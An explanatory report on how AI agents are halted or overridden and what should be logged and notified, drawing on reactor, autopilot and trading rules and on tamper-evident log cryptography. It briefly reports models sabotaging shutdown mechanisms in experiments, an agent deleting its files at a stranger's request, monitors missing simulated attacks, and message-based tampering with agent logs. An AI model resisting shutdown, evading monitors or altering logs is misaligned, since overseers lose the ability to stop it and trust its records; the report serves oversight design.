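# Logging and notification when AI agents are halted or overridden

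## Ways an AI agent is stopped, and who may need to know

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as web browsers, payment services or program code. A run is one continuous attempt at a task, from start to finish or stop. People and supervising programs sometimes stop a run early or cancel an action the agent was about to take, and someone then has to decide what to record and whom to tell. The law gives little guidance on this. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) examined forty AI laws, standards and company policies and found binding requirements to stop a system or service, or to be able to stop it, in only seven. None of the seven fully explains what the parties must preserve when they stop a system, or when they may restart it.

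A halt is any stop of a run or of a whole system before its work is done, whether temporary (a pause) or final (a shutdown). In an override, a person or supervising program cancels, reverses or replaces one action, and the agent may carry on.

### How an agent works, and where a stop can act

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. The model only produces output, and ordinary software around it, which Perez calls the program, sends it instructions, reads its output and carries out any actions requested in it. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes an agent booking a flight. The agent works out that it needs a travel reservation tool, takes the dates from the user's request and the traveller's name and date of birth from its memory, and may ask the user only for a credit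 card number.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes the loop behind such a run. The program waits for an event, such as a message from the user. It then fetches the recent conversation and any relevant long-term memories, combines them with a description of the available tools, and sends all this to the model as text. If the model outputs a tool call, meaning a structured request such as a search for flights on a certain date, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the text, and sends the longer text back to the model. The loop repeats until the run meets a condition for finishing or reaches a preset maximum number of cycles.

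The program can stop an agent between steps of this loop by not starting another cycle. It can also check each tool call before running it. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025), for example, describes a routing component that refuses calls that are malformed or break a policy. Neither method can stop a call that has already gone out, and *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that every tool call has a real-world effect, which may be irreversible. Long-term memory also outlasts the run, so an agent restarted with the same memory may take up the same task.

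An agent can also be stopped by revoking its credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let the program use an account. Perez puts great weight on credentials. A model can produce text that resists a shutdown, but that text has no effect unless the program executes it, so revoking a key or closing an account works whatever the model produces. Telling the model to stop is less dependable. In experiments by Schlatter and colleagues that Perez cites, some leading models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even under explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. The set-ups were artificial, so the results show that this can happen but are little evidence of how often it does.

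### Kinds of halt and override

The table uses the flight-booking agent as its example throughout. The provider is the organisation that develops the AI model or system and supplies it to others. The deployer, here a travel company, is the organisation that uses it or offers it to customers.

| Kind of stop | Example | Who can usually order it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing one action | The program blocks a payment above a set limit, and the agent looks for a cheaper fare | Deployer, by a rule set in advance; user, where the program asks for approval |
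| Reversing an action | A supervisor cancels a ticket that the agent has bought and claims the refund | User or deployer, if the airline allows it |
| Pausing | The program holds the run before payment until the traveller confirms the dates | User, deployer or automatic monitor |
| Ending the run after cleanup | The program releases a seat it was holding, saves the search results and closes | User, deployer or automatic monitor |
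| Killing the process | An engineer terminates the program in the middle of a booking | Deployer, or the cloud company whose server it runs on |
| Revoking credentials | The travel company cancels the agent's key to the payment account | Deployer, or the service that issued the key |
| Withdrawing a model from all customers | The provider switches the model off, and every agent that relies on it stops working | Provider, by choice or under a government order |

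Refusals and reversals are overrides, and the other ways of stopping an agent are halts. Revoking credentials is a borderline case, since the program may keep running and retry or find another route, as Perez notes of agents that lose access to one tool. A reversal is a compensating action, a new step that cancels the effect of an earlier completed one without erasing it. After a refund, for example, both the charge and the refund stay on the card statement.

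Products sold as "kill switches" mix these kinds of stop. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes a hard stop that ends the process, cuts its network connections and revokes its keys at once, and a milder "session quarantine" that suspends one troublesome thread of work without crashing the agent. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that the software company MuleSoft sells a switch that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a customer's entire account, and then blocks the agent's credentials. The security firm CrowdStrike has one that controls access to AI models. A customer who hears only that somebody "used the kill switch" therefore learns very little about what is still running.

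An abrupt stop can leave a system in a different state than an orderly shutdown. For example, a killed process may have sent a payment without receiving the confirmation, which is one reason unfinished transactions need separate treatment. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* describes a catalogue of controls that separates an immediate stop, which captures and logs the agent's state, from a later rollback, which reverts changes and isolates the agent.

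### Who can order a stop

Users routinely stop AI agents or refuse their actions. Anthropic's study of its programming agent, Claude Code, found that new users let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, so in most sessions they can still refuse individual actions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users give fewer approvals and interrupt more often, though The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the rise in interruptions as slight. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 prominent agents, puts chat agents at levels 1 to 3 of its autonomy scale and agents that operate a web browser at levels 4 and 5, where users have few chances to intervene.

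The deployer usually controls the program and its credentials, while the provider, often a different company, controls the model. Neither can stop everything. Perez counts six places where a halt can act: the model, the connections to tools, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the processors beneath them, and the power supply. Stopping the model leaves the program running, with its tool calls already issued. Shutting down the program's server leaves the model available to everyone else. Cutting the power may corrupt logs that investigators would need. *AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls whoever has technical control at a given level the "intervention owner". That may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI, so anyone ordering a stop has to know how to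 reach the intervention owner and how to verify afterwards that the stop worked.

Automatic monitors range from simple counters to other AI systems. *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026) tests several simple ones, including a cap on the number of cycles, a spending ceiling and a breaker that trips when an agent keeps repeating itself. Axios reports that OpenAI uses an AI monitor to read its agents' written reasoning and alert staff, who must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Such monitors miss some attacks, and a missed attack triggers no stop, so there is no stop to record. In Anthropic's test of its own monitoring, half of 40 simulated attacks escaped detection in all ten trials, and the monitor caught only eight of the 40 every time.

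Governments mostly act through companies, as when a United States export-control order in June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw two models from every customer. Outsiders can also stop an agent. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, shut out intruding agents without knowing that they were OpenAI's, so it could not have notified their operator. An agent can also wrongly obey someone who has no authority to stop it. Perez cites a case in which an agent shut itself down and deleted its files at the request of a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

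Perez also offers the best available count of who stops harmful AI in practice. It draws on 1,213 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms, which two language models classified independently and Perez then checked in part. Something stopped the system in 241 of them:

- a company's own decision in 76
- an order from a government agency in 58
- a court order in 41
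- a cut-off by a platform or cloud provider in 34
- an automatic technical stop in 32

Only about a tenth of the incidents involved agents, so the ranking may not hold for them. The low figure for automatic stops may also understate how often they happen, because catalogues of harms seldom include stops that work before any harm occurs.

### Who may need to know

Suppose a monitor halts the flight-booking agent after it has cancelled a traveller's old ticket but before it has bought the new one. Quite a few parties could use that information, each for a different purpose.

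- The user who set the task can check which tickets exist and finish the booking by hand before the fare rises.
- The person supervising the agent, often an employee of the travel company, can decide whether to resume the run and can look for the same fault in others.
- The deployer can move the work to staff or a backup system, and can prepare answers for customers.
- The provider can look for a defect in the model and warn other deployers. If nobody tells it, it may see only that some requests have ceased.
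- Dependent systems are the people, programs and organisations whose own work waits on the agent's output, such as a program that books an airport car once it has the flight number. They can stop waiting or switch to a fallback.
- People affected by the half-done task may never have dealt with the agent at all. If a secretary was using it, the traveller is one of them, and needs to hear about the missing ticket before leaving for the airport.
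- An authority can notice the same failure at several companies, investigate it, or order a wider stop where it has the power.
- The public, including researchers and journalists, can compare companies and learn which systems fail.

Systems that depend on the agent are the easiest to forget, because the person who stops it may not know they exist. Under the voluntary risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as summarised in EPIC's *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, organisations should understand the upstream and downstream consequences of bypassing or deactivating an AI system. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, advises organisations that rely on AI to have their own plan for a shutdown. Such a plan is of limited use if nobody promptly tells the organisation that a shutdown has happened.

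Information does not always help the party that receives it. California and New York both require developers of the most capable models to report certain incidents to a state office, but Perez observes that neither statute specifies what the office should do with a report or ensures that the office has the expertise to intervene.

### The log, the halt notice and the incident report

Three kinds of document can follow a stop, and discussions of "transparency" tend to conflate them. A log is a chronological record of events, made as they happen. A halt notice is a message to an affected party that someone has stopped or overridden an agent, with the consequences for that party. An incident report is an account of a harmful or dangerous event, sent to an authority or other body, usually by a legal deadline.

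In the flight example, the log would record the cancellation of the old ticket, the airline's reply, the monitor's alarm and the halt, each with its time. Nobody outside the travel company would need to see it. The halt notice could take two sentences to tell the traveller that the old ticket was cancelled, that no new one exists, and what number to call. It has to arrive within minutes to be useful. The airport-car program would need the same information in a machine-readable form. There would probably be no incident report, because a lost plane ticket is far less serious than the harms that AI reporting laws cover.

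Logs, notices and incident reports can each exist without the others. A company may keep excellent logs without notifying anyone. It may also send a notice that the recipient cannot check because the log is missing or altered. And an agent can do serious damage in a run that ends normally, which calls for an incident report even though there was no halt.

### Duties triggered by a stop and duties triggered by harm

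A law that requires a record or notification must specify what event triggers the duty, and most AI laws specify a harm or a danger. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require reports of "critical safety incidents", a category that includes some dangerous conduct before anyone is hurt, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. Vietnam's AI law requires developers and providers to notify the authorities of serious incidents. Under laws like these, a halt does not by itself trigger a report, so a provider could switch a model off for every customer without having to report it, as long as no incident covered by the law had occurred.

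China's 2026 rules for human-like chat services, which Perez includes in the survey, come closer to the other type. Article 20 requires that users be notified before a service ends, whether or not anyone has been harmed. Article 24 is a hybrid because a provider that discovers a major security threat must both limit or stop the service and store the records. Both articles concern a service as a whole and were not written for an agent that someone halts halfway through a purchase.

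A reporting duty can be tied to the stop itself because a stop is a definite event that a program can detect and timestamp without anyone's judgement. A duty tied to harm requires someone to judge whether the harm or danger is serious enough, and Perez finds that AI laws often leave that judgement to the company they regulate. A duty tied to harm also misses stops that prevented it. If a monitor halts an agent just before it wipes a database, there may be nothing to report, even though other companies using the same model would want to know.

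The obvious objection to recording and reporting every halt is volume, since an agent is halted whenever it reaches a spending limit or a user changes their mind. A regulator that received a report of each halt would soon stop reading them. Staff might also hesitate to stop an agent if doing so always brought paperwork, which would reduce safety. This is a strong objection to filing an incident report for every halt but only a weak one to logging them, because adding a line to a log takes almost no effort. The objection to halt notices falls somewhere in between, and whether to send one probably depends on whether anyone is waiting for the agent's work.

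A duty tied only to stops would also miss a great deal of harm. In 972 of Perez's 1,213 incidents, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. That count includes cases where the system was withdrawn only after the harm was complete. When a security robot ran into a small child at a Californian shopping mall in 2016, the mall docked its robots within days, but Perez codes the case as having no stop. A rule that included late withdrawals would therefore cover some of the 972. The database collects only harms and near harms, so the number of halts that take place where nothing has gone wrong is unknown.

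## Earlier rules for stopping automation in reactors, aircraft and stock markets

Nuclear plants, airliners and trading firms relied on automatic systems long before AI agents existed, and their regulators require different things after a stop. In the United States, a reactor's operator must report nearly every unplanned emergency shutdown to the government within hours, even if it harmed nobody. When an autopilot disengages, the pilots get an immediate warning and the flight recorder stores the change, but normally nobody files a report. Trading firms must keep detailed records and, in the European Union, must be able to cancel all their orders at once, but they do not have to report each time they do so.

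### Reactor shutdowns

A reactor trip, or scram, is a rapid shutdown in which control rods enter the core and end the chain reaction within seconds. The reactor protection system trips the reactor automatically when a measurement such as pressure passes its limit, and operators can also trip it by hand.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued its immediate reporting rule in February 1980, eleven months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The rule gave operators one hour to report any of 12 types of significant event, according to the NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule*. Operators called an operations centre on a dedicated telephone line. The NRC announced at the time that a duty officer was available there 24 hours a day.

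The NRC has since shortened the list and introduced longer deadlines for less urgent events. The current duties are in Title 10 of the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Section 50.72, *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, covers the first call. Section 50.73, *Licensee event report system*, covers a written report due within 60 days of discovering the event.

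| Event | Deadline for the call | Written report |
|---|---|---|
| Declared emergency | 1 hour after the declaration | If the event also meets the criteria for one |
| Staff depart from the plant's technical specifications to protect the public in an emergency | 1 hour | Yes |
| Shutdown that the technical specifications require | 4 hours after it begins | If the plant completes the shutdown |
| Trip, automatic or manual, while the chain reaction is running | 4 hours | Yes |
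| Genuine trip signal when the chain reaction has already stopped | 8 hours | Yes |
| Routine planned shutdown, such as for refuelling | None | None |

The technical specifications are the operating limits in a plant's licence. Required shutdowns and trips trigger the call even if the event damaged nothing and released no radiation. If a faulty sensor trips a healthy reactor, the plant must still call within four hours, because the paragraph on trips, unlike the one on emergency cooling discharges, does not require a "valid signal". Trips that are part of a pre-planned sequence are exempt.

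The first call can be incomplete. While the event continues, the operator must immediately report any worsening, the results of its assessments, how well its countermeasures are working, and anything about the plant's behaviour that it does not understand. The NRC can also ask the operator to keep the line open.

The written report supplies the explanation. It has to include:

- the state of the plant beforehand, including any equipment already out of service that contributed to the event
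- dates and approximate times
- the cause of each equipment failure or human error, if known, and the manufacturer and model of each component that failed
- what the safety systems did, and whether staff or automatic controls started them
- the consequences for safety, including which backups could have done the failed equipment's job
- corrective actions, earlier similar events at the plant, and the name of someone who can answer questions

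The narrative must make sense to a reader who knows reactors in general but not this plant, because staff at other plants may use the same type of pump. An NRC training text lists two purposes for the whole reporting system: helping emergency response and feeding operating experience back to the plants. The public can also follow events through the NRC's *Event Notification Reports for 2025* (2025), which has entries for almost every working day.

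The industry has long argued that some of these calls are unnecessary. The NRC's *reporting requirements for nuclear power reactors and independent spent fuel storage installations* (2000) cut reports on events of little or no safety significance. In 2018, the Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association, asked for an end to all non-emergency notifications, according to Nuclear News' *NRC to consider eliminating nonemergency notification requirements* (2021). Several industry commenters told the NRC (2021) that they learn from other plants mainly through the written reports.

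The NRC staff's draft analysis proposed to drop six notification duties but kept the duty to call in reactor trips and required shutdowns. The staff were looking for reports to cut, so this is fairly good evidence that a regulator finds reports of stops useful. The calls are also cheap. The draft put the net saving from its changes at about $8.1 million over 1,431 reactor-years, or less than $6,000 per reactor each year. The final list may differ. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026) describes a broader package that would update these notifications, and the final rule is planned for 31 March 2027 (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline*, 2026).

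Counting stops can also discourage them. Since 2000 the NRC has rated plants partly on how often they trip unexpectedly, including manual trips. Industry representatives objected early on that this might make operators hesitate to trip a reactor manually.

### Autopilot warnings

In December 1972 an Eastern Air Lines jet slowly descended into the Florida Everglades while its crew dealt with a faulty landing-gear light. Someone had apparently nudged the control column, which released the autopilot's altitude hold. Nobody noticed in time.

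The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tightened its autopilot standards in 2006. AIN's *FAA issues revised autopilot standards* (2006) explains that earlier designs might give a crew only subtle signs of a failure. Flight International reports that the FAA knew of no business-jet crash caused by such systems, but it cited four incidents, involving autopilot disconnection or improper pilot procedures, that could easily have become accidents.

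Under the current rule, eCFR's *Flight guidance system*, after the autopilot disengages each pilot must receive a timely visual and audible warning that differs from every other cockpit warning. A caution is enough when the autothrust, which controls engine power, disengages. The warning is required even when a pilot switches the autopilot off deliberately, presumably because the other pilot needs to know. More generally, the FAA (2013) explains in its guidance that cockpit warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses, and that the crew must normally be able to acknowledge and silence them.

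The rule also limits how much disengaging the autopilot may disturb the flight path. The disturbance must be slight under normal conditions and may be larger under rare or abnormal ones, but recovery must not demand exceptional skill or strength. The FAA's *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), its guidance on showing compliance, adds that the crew should normally be alerted to anything that could make the aircraft very hard to fly by hand after the autopilot disengages. Manufacturers also have to consider that the autopilot might fail to disengage, and the guidance includes this and crew override in its material on flight tests and simulation.

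A warning can work as designed and still omit the information the crew most needs. In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected with its alarm. The pilots knew they had control, but they stalled the aircraft. It hit the sea less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people aboard. French investigators concluded in 2012 that the crew's lack of a clear display showing the airspeed conflict, which the computers had detected, contributed to the accident. A halt notice that gives no reason could leave an AI agent's supervisor in a similar position.

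### Flight recorders

The investigators could reconstruct those minutes because a search team recovered the recorders from a depth of almost 4,000 metres. US rules for airliners list up to 91 measurements for the flight data recorder, depending on the aircraft's age and type. These include which modes the automatic flight controls are in and whether the autopilot, autothrottle and master warning are on. The recorder also stores the pilots' control inputs separately from the positions of the control surfaces, which helps investigators distinguish what the crew asked for from what the aircraft did. A second recorder captures the voices and alarms in the cockpit.

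Neither the flight data recorder nor the cockpit voice recorder helps fly the aircraft. If the only record were in the autopilot's own memory, a fault that disabled the autopilot could also destroy the record. The rules therefore require a separate crash-resistant container, mounted as far back as practicable, and the most reliable power supply that does not endanger essential equipment. Separation also makes it harder for people with something to hide to alter the record. After an accident, the airline must preserve the recorders for investigators. These protections are physical and legal, whereas tamper-evident software logs use cryptography. Carmakers later adopted a simpler version of the recorder.

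A separate recorder still needs power and data from the machine it records. Both recorders on the Jeju Air jet that crashed at Muan, South Korea, in December 2024 stopped about four minutes before the crash.

Aircraft operators must immediately notify US accident investigators of accidents and specified serious incidents, such as a flight control failure or an in-flight fire. An autopilot disconnection does not by itself require a report. In aviation, then, stopping the automation triggers a warning and a log entry, while reports are mandatory mostly for events involving danger or harm.

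### Confidential reports and fear of blame

That leaves out many mistakes that caused no harm. In December 1974 a TWA jet struck a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

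The FAA opened a voluntary reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the collection of reports. Under its Aviation Safety Reporting System, a pilot, controller or mechanic describes what went wrong, and NASA's analysts may call with questions. The analysts remove the identifying details and return the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name. NASA publishes many of the anonymous accounts and sends alerts about hazards to those who can fix them.

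The immunity is limited. The FAA may not use the reports themselves as evidence for enforcement, except where they concern an accident or a crime. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension when all of these conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of competence
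- the FAA has found no other violation by that person in the previous five years
- the person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of learning about it

NASA has received well over 1.5 million reports. They help uncover hazards but cannot show how common a hazard is, because people choose whether to report and have an extra reason to do so when they may have broken a rule. A confidential scheme can therefore complement automatic logs but not replace them.

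### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of US shares. On 1 August 2012, its automatic order router lost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what happened in an October 2013 order.

Knight had written new code for the router, but a technician did not copy it to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on, so the old function ran again on that server. Knight had also moved the code that counted completed trades, so Power Peg kept sending orders after a customer's order had been filled. While handling 212 small customer orders, the router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares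 and had sold $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own.

Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of Knight's staff. The emails referred to the router and included the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, staff generally did not read them when they arrived, and nobody had the job of acting on them.

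While trying to stop the losses, staff made them worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no written procedure for such an incident. Its main tool for monitoring positions relied on people watching a screen and raised no automatic alarm. The firm's capital limits did not block further orders.

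### Kill functionality and trading records

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, already applied to Knight. It requires brokers to have automatic controls that reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that look mistaken or duplicated. The broker must keep a written description of the controls, review them every year and have its chief executive certify them. Surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule. However, the rule does not mention a kill switch or require a broker to tell the SEC when a control blocks an order or when staff turn off an algorithm.

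The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, in force for trading firms since January 2018, is more explicit. A firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue it uses ("kill functionality"). It must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. Compliance staff must always have access to the kill functionality or be able to reach someone who does.

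Several other provisions would have helped at Knight. Monitoring systems must raise alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. Firms must record who made and who approved each material change to their trading software, and when. If an algorithm repeats a strategy more than a set number of times, the system must switch off until a designated member of staff re-enables it. Perez found that AI laws largely lack such clear rules on restarting.

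Cancelling orders does not undo completed trades. If Knight had used kill functionality after 45 minutes, it would still have held billions of dollars in unwanted positions. The regulation therefore requires firms to plan how to manage outstanding orders and positions after a shutdown, and to be able to shut down without disrupting the market.

High-frequency traders must keep time-sequenced records of their orders, including cancellations, for five years and give them to the authorities on request. Using the kill functionality therefore leaves a record but does not in itself require a report. Since January 2025, a separate EU law has required financial firms to report computer incidents serious enough to be classified as major. The report is due within four hours of that classification and no later than 24 hours after the firm becomes aware of the incident.

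Stock exchanges come closer to issuing halt notices. When a US exchange pauses trading in a share, it publishes the time of the pause and a code for the reason, and later announces when trading will resume. Trading programs elsewhere can read the notice and hold their own orders.

### What carries over to AI agents

Some of these arrangements would be easy to copy. The program around an agent can immediately warn the agent's supervisor and give a reason, and a fuller explanation can follow weeks later, as it does after a reactor trip. The deployer can keep the log on a system that the agent cannot alter. A duty to link every action to a responsible person or firm would also be valuable, since Hugging Face could not tell whose agents it was shutting out in July 2026.

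The reactor rule is harder to copy because it depends on trips being rare. The United States has fewer than 100 operating reactors, and each trips less than once a year on average, so the NRC can handle a report of every unplanned trip. Users, by contrast, interrupt agents constantly. A regulator could ask for reports of unplanned halts only, but an agent has no licence or operating manual that defines which halts were planned.

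Detailed rules are also possible in these fields because the equipment changes slowly and is similar from one reactor or aircraft to the next. The NRC can name the cooling systems whose activation must be reported, and the FAA can list 91 measurements. An AI agent, by contrast, may use different tools in each run. The autopilot warning also relies on two trained pilots being in their seats, while an agent's user may be asleep when the halt notice arrives.

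Reactor operators know whom to call, and they reach an agency that knows their plant. A company that halts an AI agent often has no such regulator. Confidential reporting would also need adapting. The FAA can protect pilots because it controls the penalty they fear, the loss of a licence. An engineer who halts an agent too late has no licence to lose and is more likely to fear a manager or a lawsuit, so a safety agency's promise alone would offer little protection.

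## Tamper-evident logs, from 1997 to their use on AI agents

An AI agent's log is usually a file or database that anyone with enough access can edit. After a disputed halt, the people with that access may work for the company under investigation. Since the 1990s, cryptographers have developed logs that let outsiders detect such edits. These logs cannot reveal events that were never recorded, and the events just before a sudden halt are the most likely to be missing.

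### Hash chains

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32-byte hashes. The same data always gives the same hash, but changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody has published a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same SHA-256 hash. Comparing a file's current hash with an earlier one is therefore a quick way to check whether the file has changed.

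In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers the entry's text and the previous entry's hash. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for sealing the records of agent runs, traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta, who used it to time-stamp documents. Here is a chain for the flight-booking agent, with invented four-character hashes.

| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02 Agent cancels the old ticket | 0000 | 7c1e |
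| 2 | 14:03 Airline confirms the cancellation | 7c1e | b94a |
| 3 | 14:04 Monitor raises an alarm | b94a | 20d7 |
| 4 | 14:41 Supervisor halts the run | 20d7 | e85f |

Suppose an employee changes the time in entry 3 to 14:40 to hide the 37 minutes between the alarm and the halt. The edited entry has a different hash, say 5d13, which does not match the 20d7 stored beside it. If the employee also replaces the stored hash, entry 4 still contains 20d7 as its previous hash. Correcting entry 4 changes its own hash, so the log no longer ends in e85f.

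*aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, keeps its audit log as a hash chain. A checking program recalculates the chain from the beginning and reports the first break, stating whether it is a gap in the numbering or a hash that does not match.

A plain chain fails if the employee controls the whole log. A program can recalculate every hash after the edit almost instantly, producing a valid chain with a different final hash. Deleting entries 3 and 4, which record the alarm and the halt, is even easier, and the first two entries still form a valid chain. An auditor can detect either change only by comparing the log with a copy of the final hash, e85f, kept by someone else.

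### Keys that change after every entry

A message authentication code is a tag that only the holder of a secret key can calculate. Adding one to each log entry stops outsiders from forging entries, but the machine that writes the log has to hold the key, so an attacker who takes over the machine gets it too. In 1997, Bellare and Yee proposed changing the key as the log grows so that a stolen key can't be used to forge earlier entries, a property called forward security.

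Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, combined changing keys with a hash chain:

1. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere agree on a first secret key.
2. The logging machine writes an entry, extends the hash chain and uses the key to tag the chain's latest hash.
3. It hashes the key to produce the next one and destroys the old key.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for every further entry.

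An attacker who takes over the logging machine after entry 1,000 finds only the key for entry 1,001. Nobody can run the hash function backwards to recover the earlier keys, so the attacker cannot forge tags for the first 1,000 entries. The trusted machine still has the first key, so it can calculate all the others and check every tag.

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledged that an attacker who takes over the machine controls what it logs from then on. They also noted that cryptography cannot prevent deletion, which would require a medium that cannot be erased, such as a writable CD-ROM or a paper printout. Their scheme is unnecessary if the logging machine always has a fast, reliable connection to the trusted one, because it can send each entry there. Many AI agents are in that position today, since they contact a model over the internet at every step.

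Their design also includes a closing record. In an orderly shutdown, the machine writes a final entry and destroys the last key. An attacker then cannot add entries or make the log appear to end earlier. A killed process never writes a closing record, so an auditor who finds none knows that something went wrong, but not whether a crash destroyed the last entries or somebody deleted them.

In 2008, Ma and Tsudik showed in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* that when each log entry has its own tag, an intruder could delete the latest entries undetected, because the trusted machine cannot tell how long the log should be. Intruders want to delete these entries because they were made just before the break-in. Ma and Tsudik's scheme combines the tags of all the entries into a single tag and erases the individual ones, so an intruder cannot remove one entry's contribution. However, checking one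 entry then requires checking the entire log.

### Tree-structured logs and outside witnesses

Chains are also slow to check. To confirm that the first of a million entries belongs to a chain, an auditor who knows only the final hash has to work through all the later entries. In 2009, Crosby and Wallach published a log based on a tree of hashes (a Merkle tree), which makes the proofs much shorter.

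For a log of eight entries, the program hashes each entry, giving h1 to h8. It then hashes these in pairs: h1 and h2 give h12, h3 and h4 give h34, and so on. It pairs the results again to get h1234 and h5678, and hashes those two together to get a single root. To prove that entry 3 belongs to the log, the operator supplies h4, h12 and h5678. The auditor hashes entry 3, combines the result with h4, then h12, then h5678, and should arrive at the root.

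Doubling the log's size adds only one hash to the proof. The proof for a log of about a million (2^20) entries therefore contains 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes with SHA-256.

An auditor can use the same tree to check that a log has only grown. If the log had four entries last month, its root was h1234. If combining that old root with h5678 gives today's root, nobody has changed the first four entries since.

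An operator could still keep two versions of the log and show one to the regulator and the other to a customer. Each version would pass every check described so far. Certificate Transparency (2013) deals with this problem for website certificates, the files a browser uses to check that it has reached the real site. It records certificates in public tree-structured logs that outside witnesses can watch. A witness who keeps a log's old roots will notice if the operator rewrites earlier entries, and two witnesses who compare roots will notice if they have seen different versions. A witness needs only the root, so the entries of an agent's log could remain private.

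Without a witness, the cryptography does little to settle a dispute with the operator. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log within the operator's own systems may provide tamper evidence but still requires outsiders to trust the operator.

### Logs on current agents

Few agents use any of these methods. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* found that most of the open-source agents it covered keep a simple log file, which a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite. The paper also describes attempts to tamper with the logs of four popular agents by sending them messages, without access to their machines. The attempts succeeded on OpenClaw, IronClaw (the one whose developers made security their main goal) and NemoClaw, but failed on Nanobot.

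In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to read the source code of sixteen frameworks for running agents. The model found no framework that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it, and a second model from another company found none either. Three of the frameworks have an append-only log, but the framework itself writes it.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines a chain, trees and a public witness in a working prototype. The recorder intercepts each tool call, writes an entry in a fixed format and adds the hash of the previous entry. After a set number of entries, 100 in the main tests, it builds a tree from them and hashes the root together with the result for the previous batch, so that deleting a whole batch leaves a visible gap. It publishes the resulting 32 bytes on a public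 blockchain, a database that many independent computers maintain and no single company can rewrite. The recorder can also encrypt the entries' contents and store them elsewhere, which lets the operator give an auditor the keys to selected entries without revealing the rest.

The overhead is small. Recording one event took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. Closing a batch took around 30 milliseconds, mostly to prepare and sign the blockchain transaction. Publishing the roots for 100,000 events would cost an estimated $2.30 on a secondary network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain.

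They then tampered with a log of 10,000 simulated events at ten positions, including the last two. The table shows how often the recorder's checks detected each kind of tampering.

| Tampering | Chain only | Chain and trees | Chain, trees and published roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
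| Keeping two versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed changes only at the final entry, which has no later entry to reveal them. The trees caught those changes too, but the 10,000 events divided exactly into 100 batches, so the recorder had sealed the last entry before the tampering began. A kill in the middle of a batch can leave up to 99 entries with no tree and no published root. At one event per second, that is more than a minute and a half of activity, and probably the part an investigator most wants to see. Using batches of ten events shortens the exposed period to about ten seconds and raises the cost per 100,000 events to about $23.

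A blockchain makes sense mainly when the parties have not agreed on an auditor, as might happen if a deployer and a provider blame each other for a halt. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that a public log or a time-stamping service may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have agreed on one. For a company's internal audits, they recommend storage that nobody can overwrite. The tests did not include any of these alternatives.

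### Intact logs with missing entries

*Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly leaves out completeness. If an action bypasses the recorder, there is no entry to protect, and every check still succeeds.

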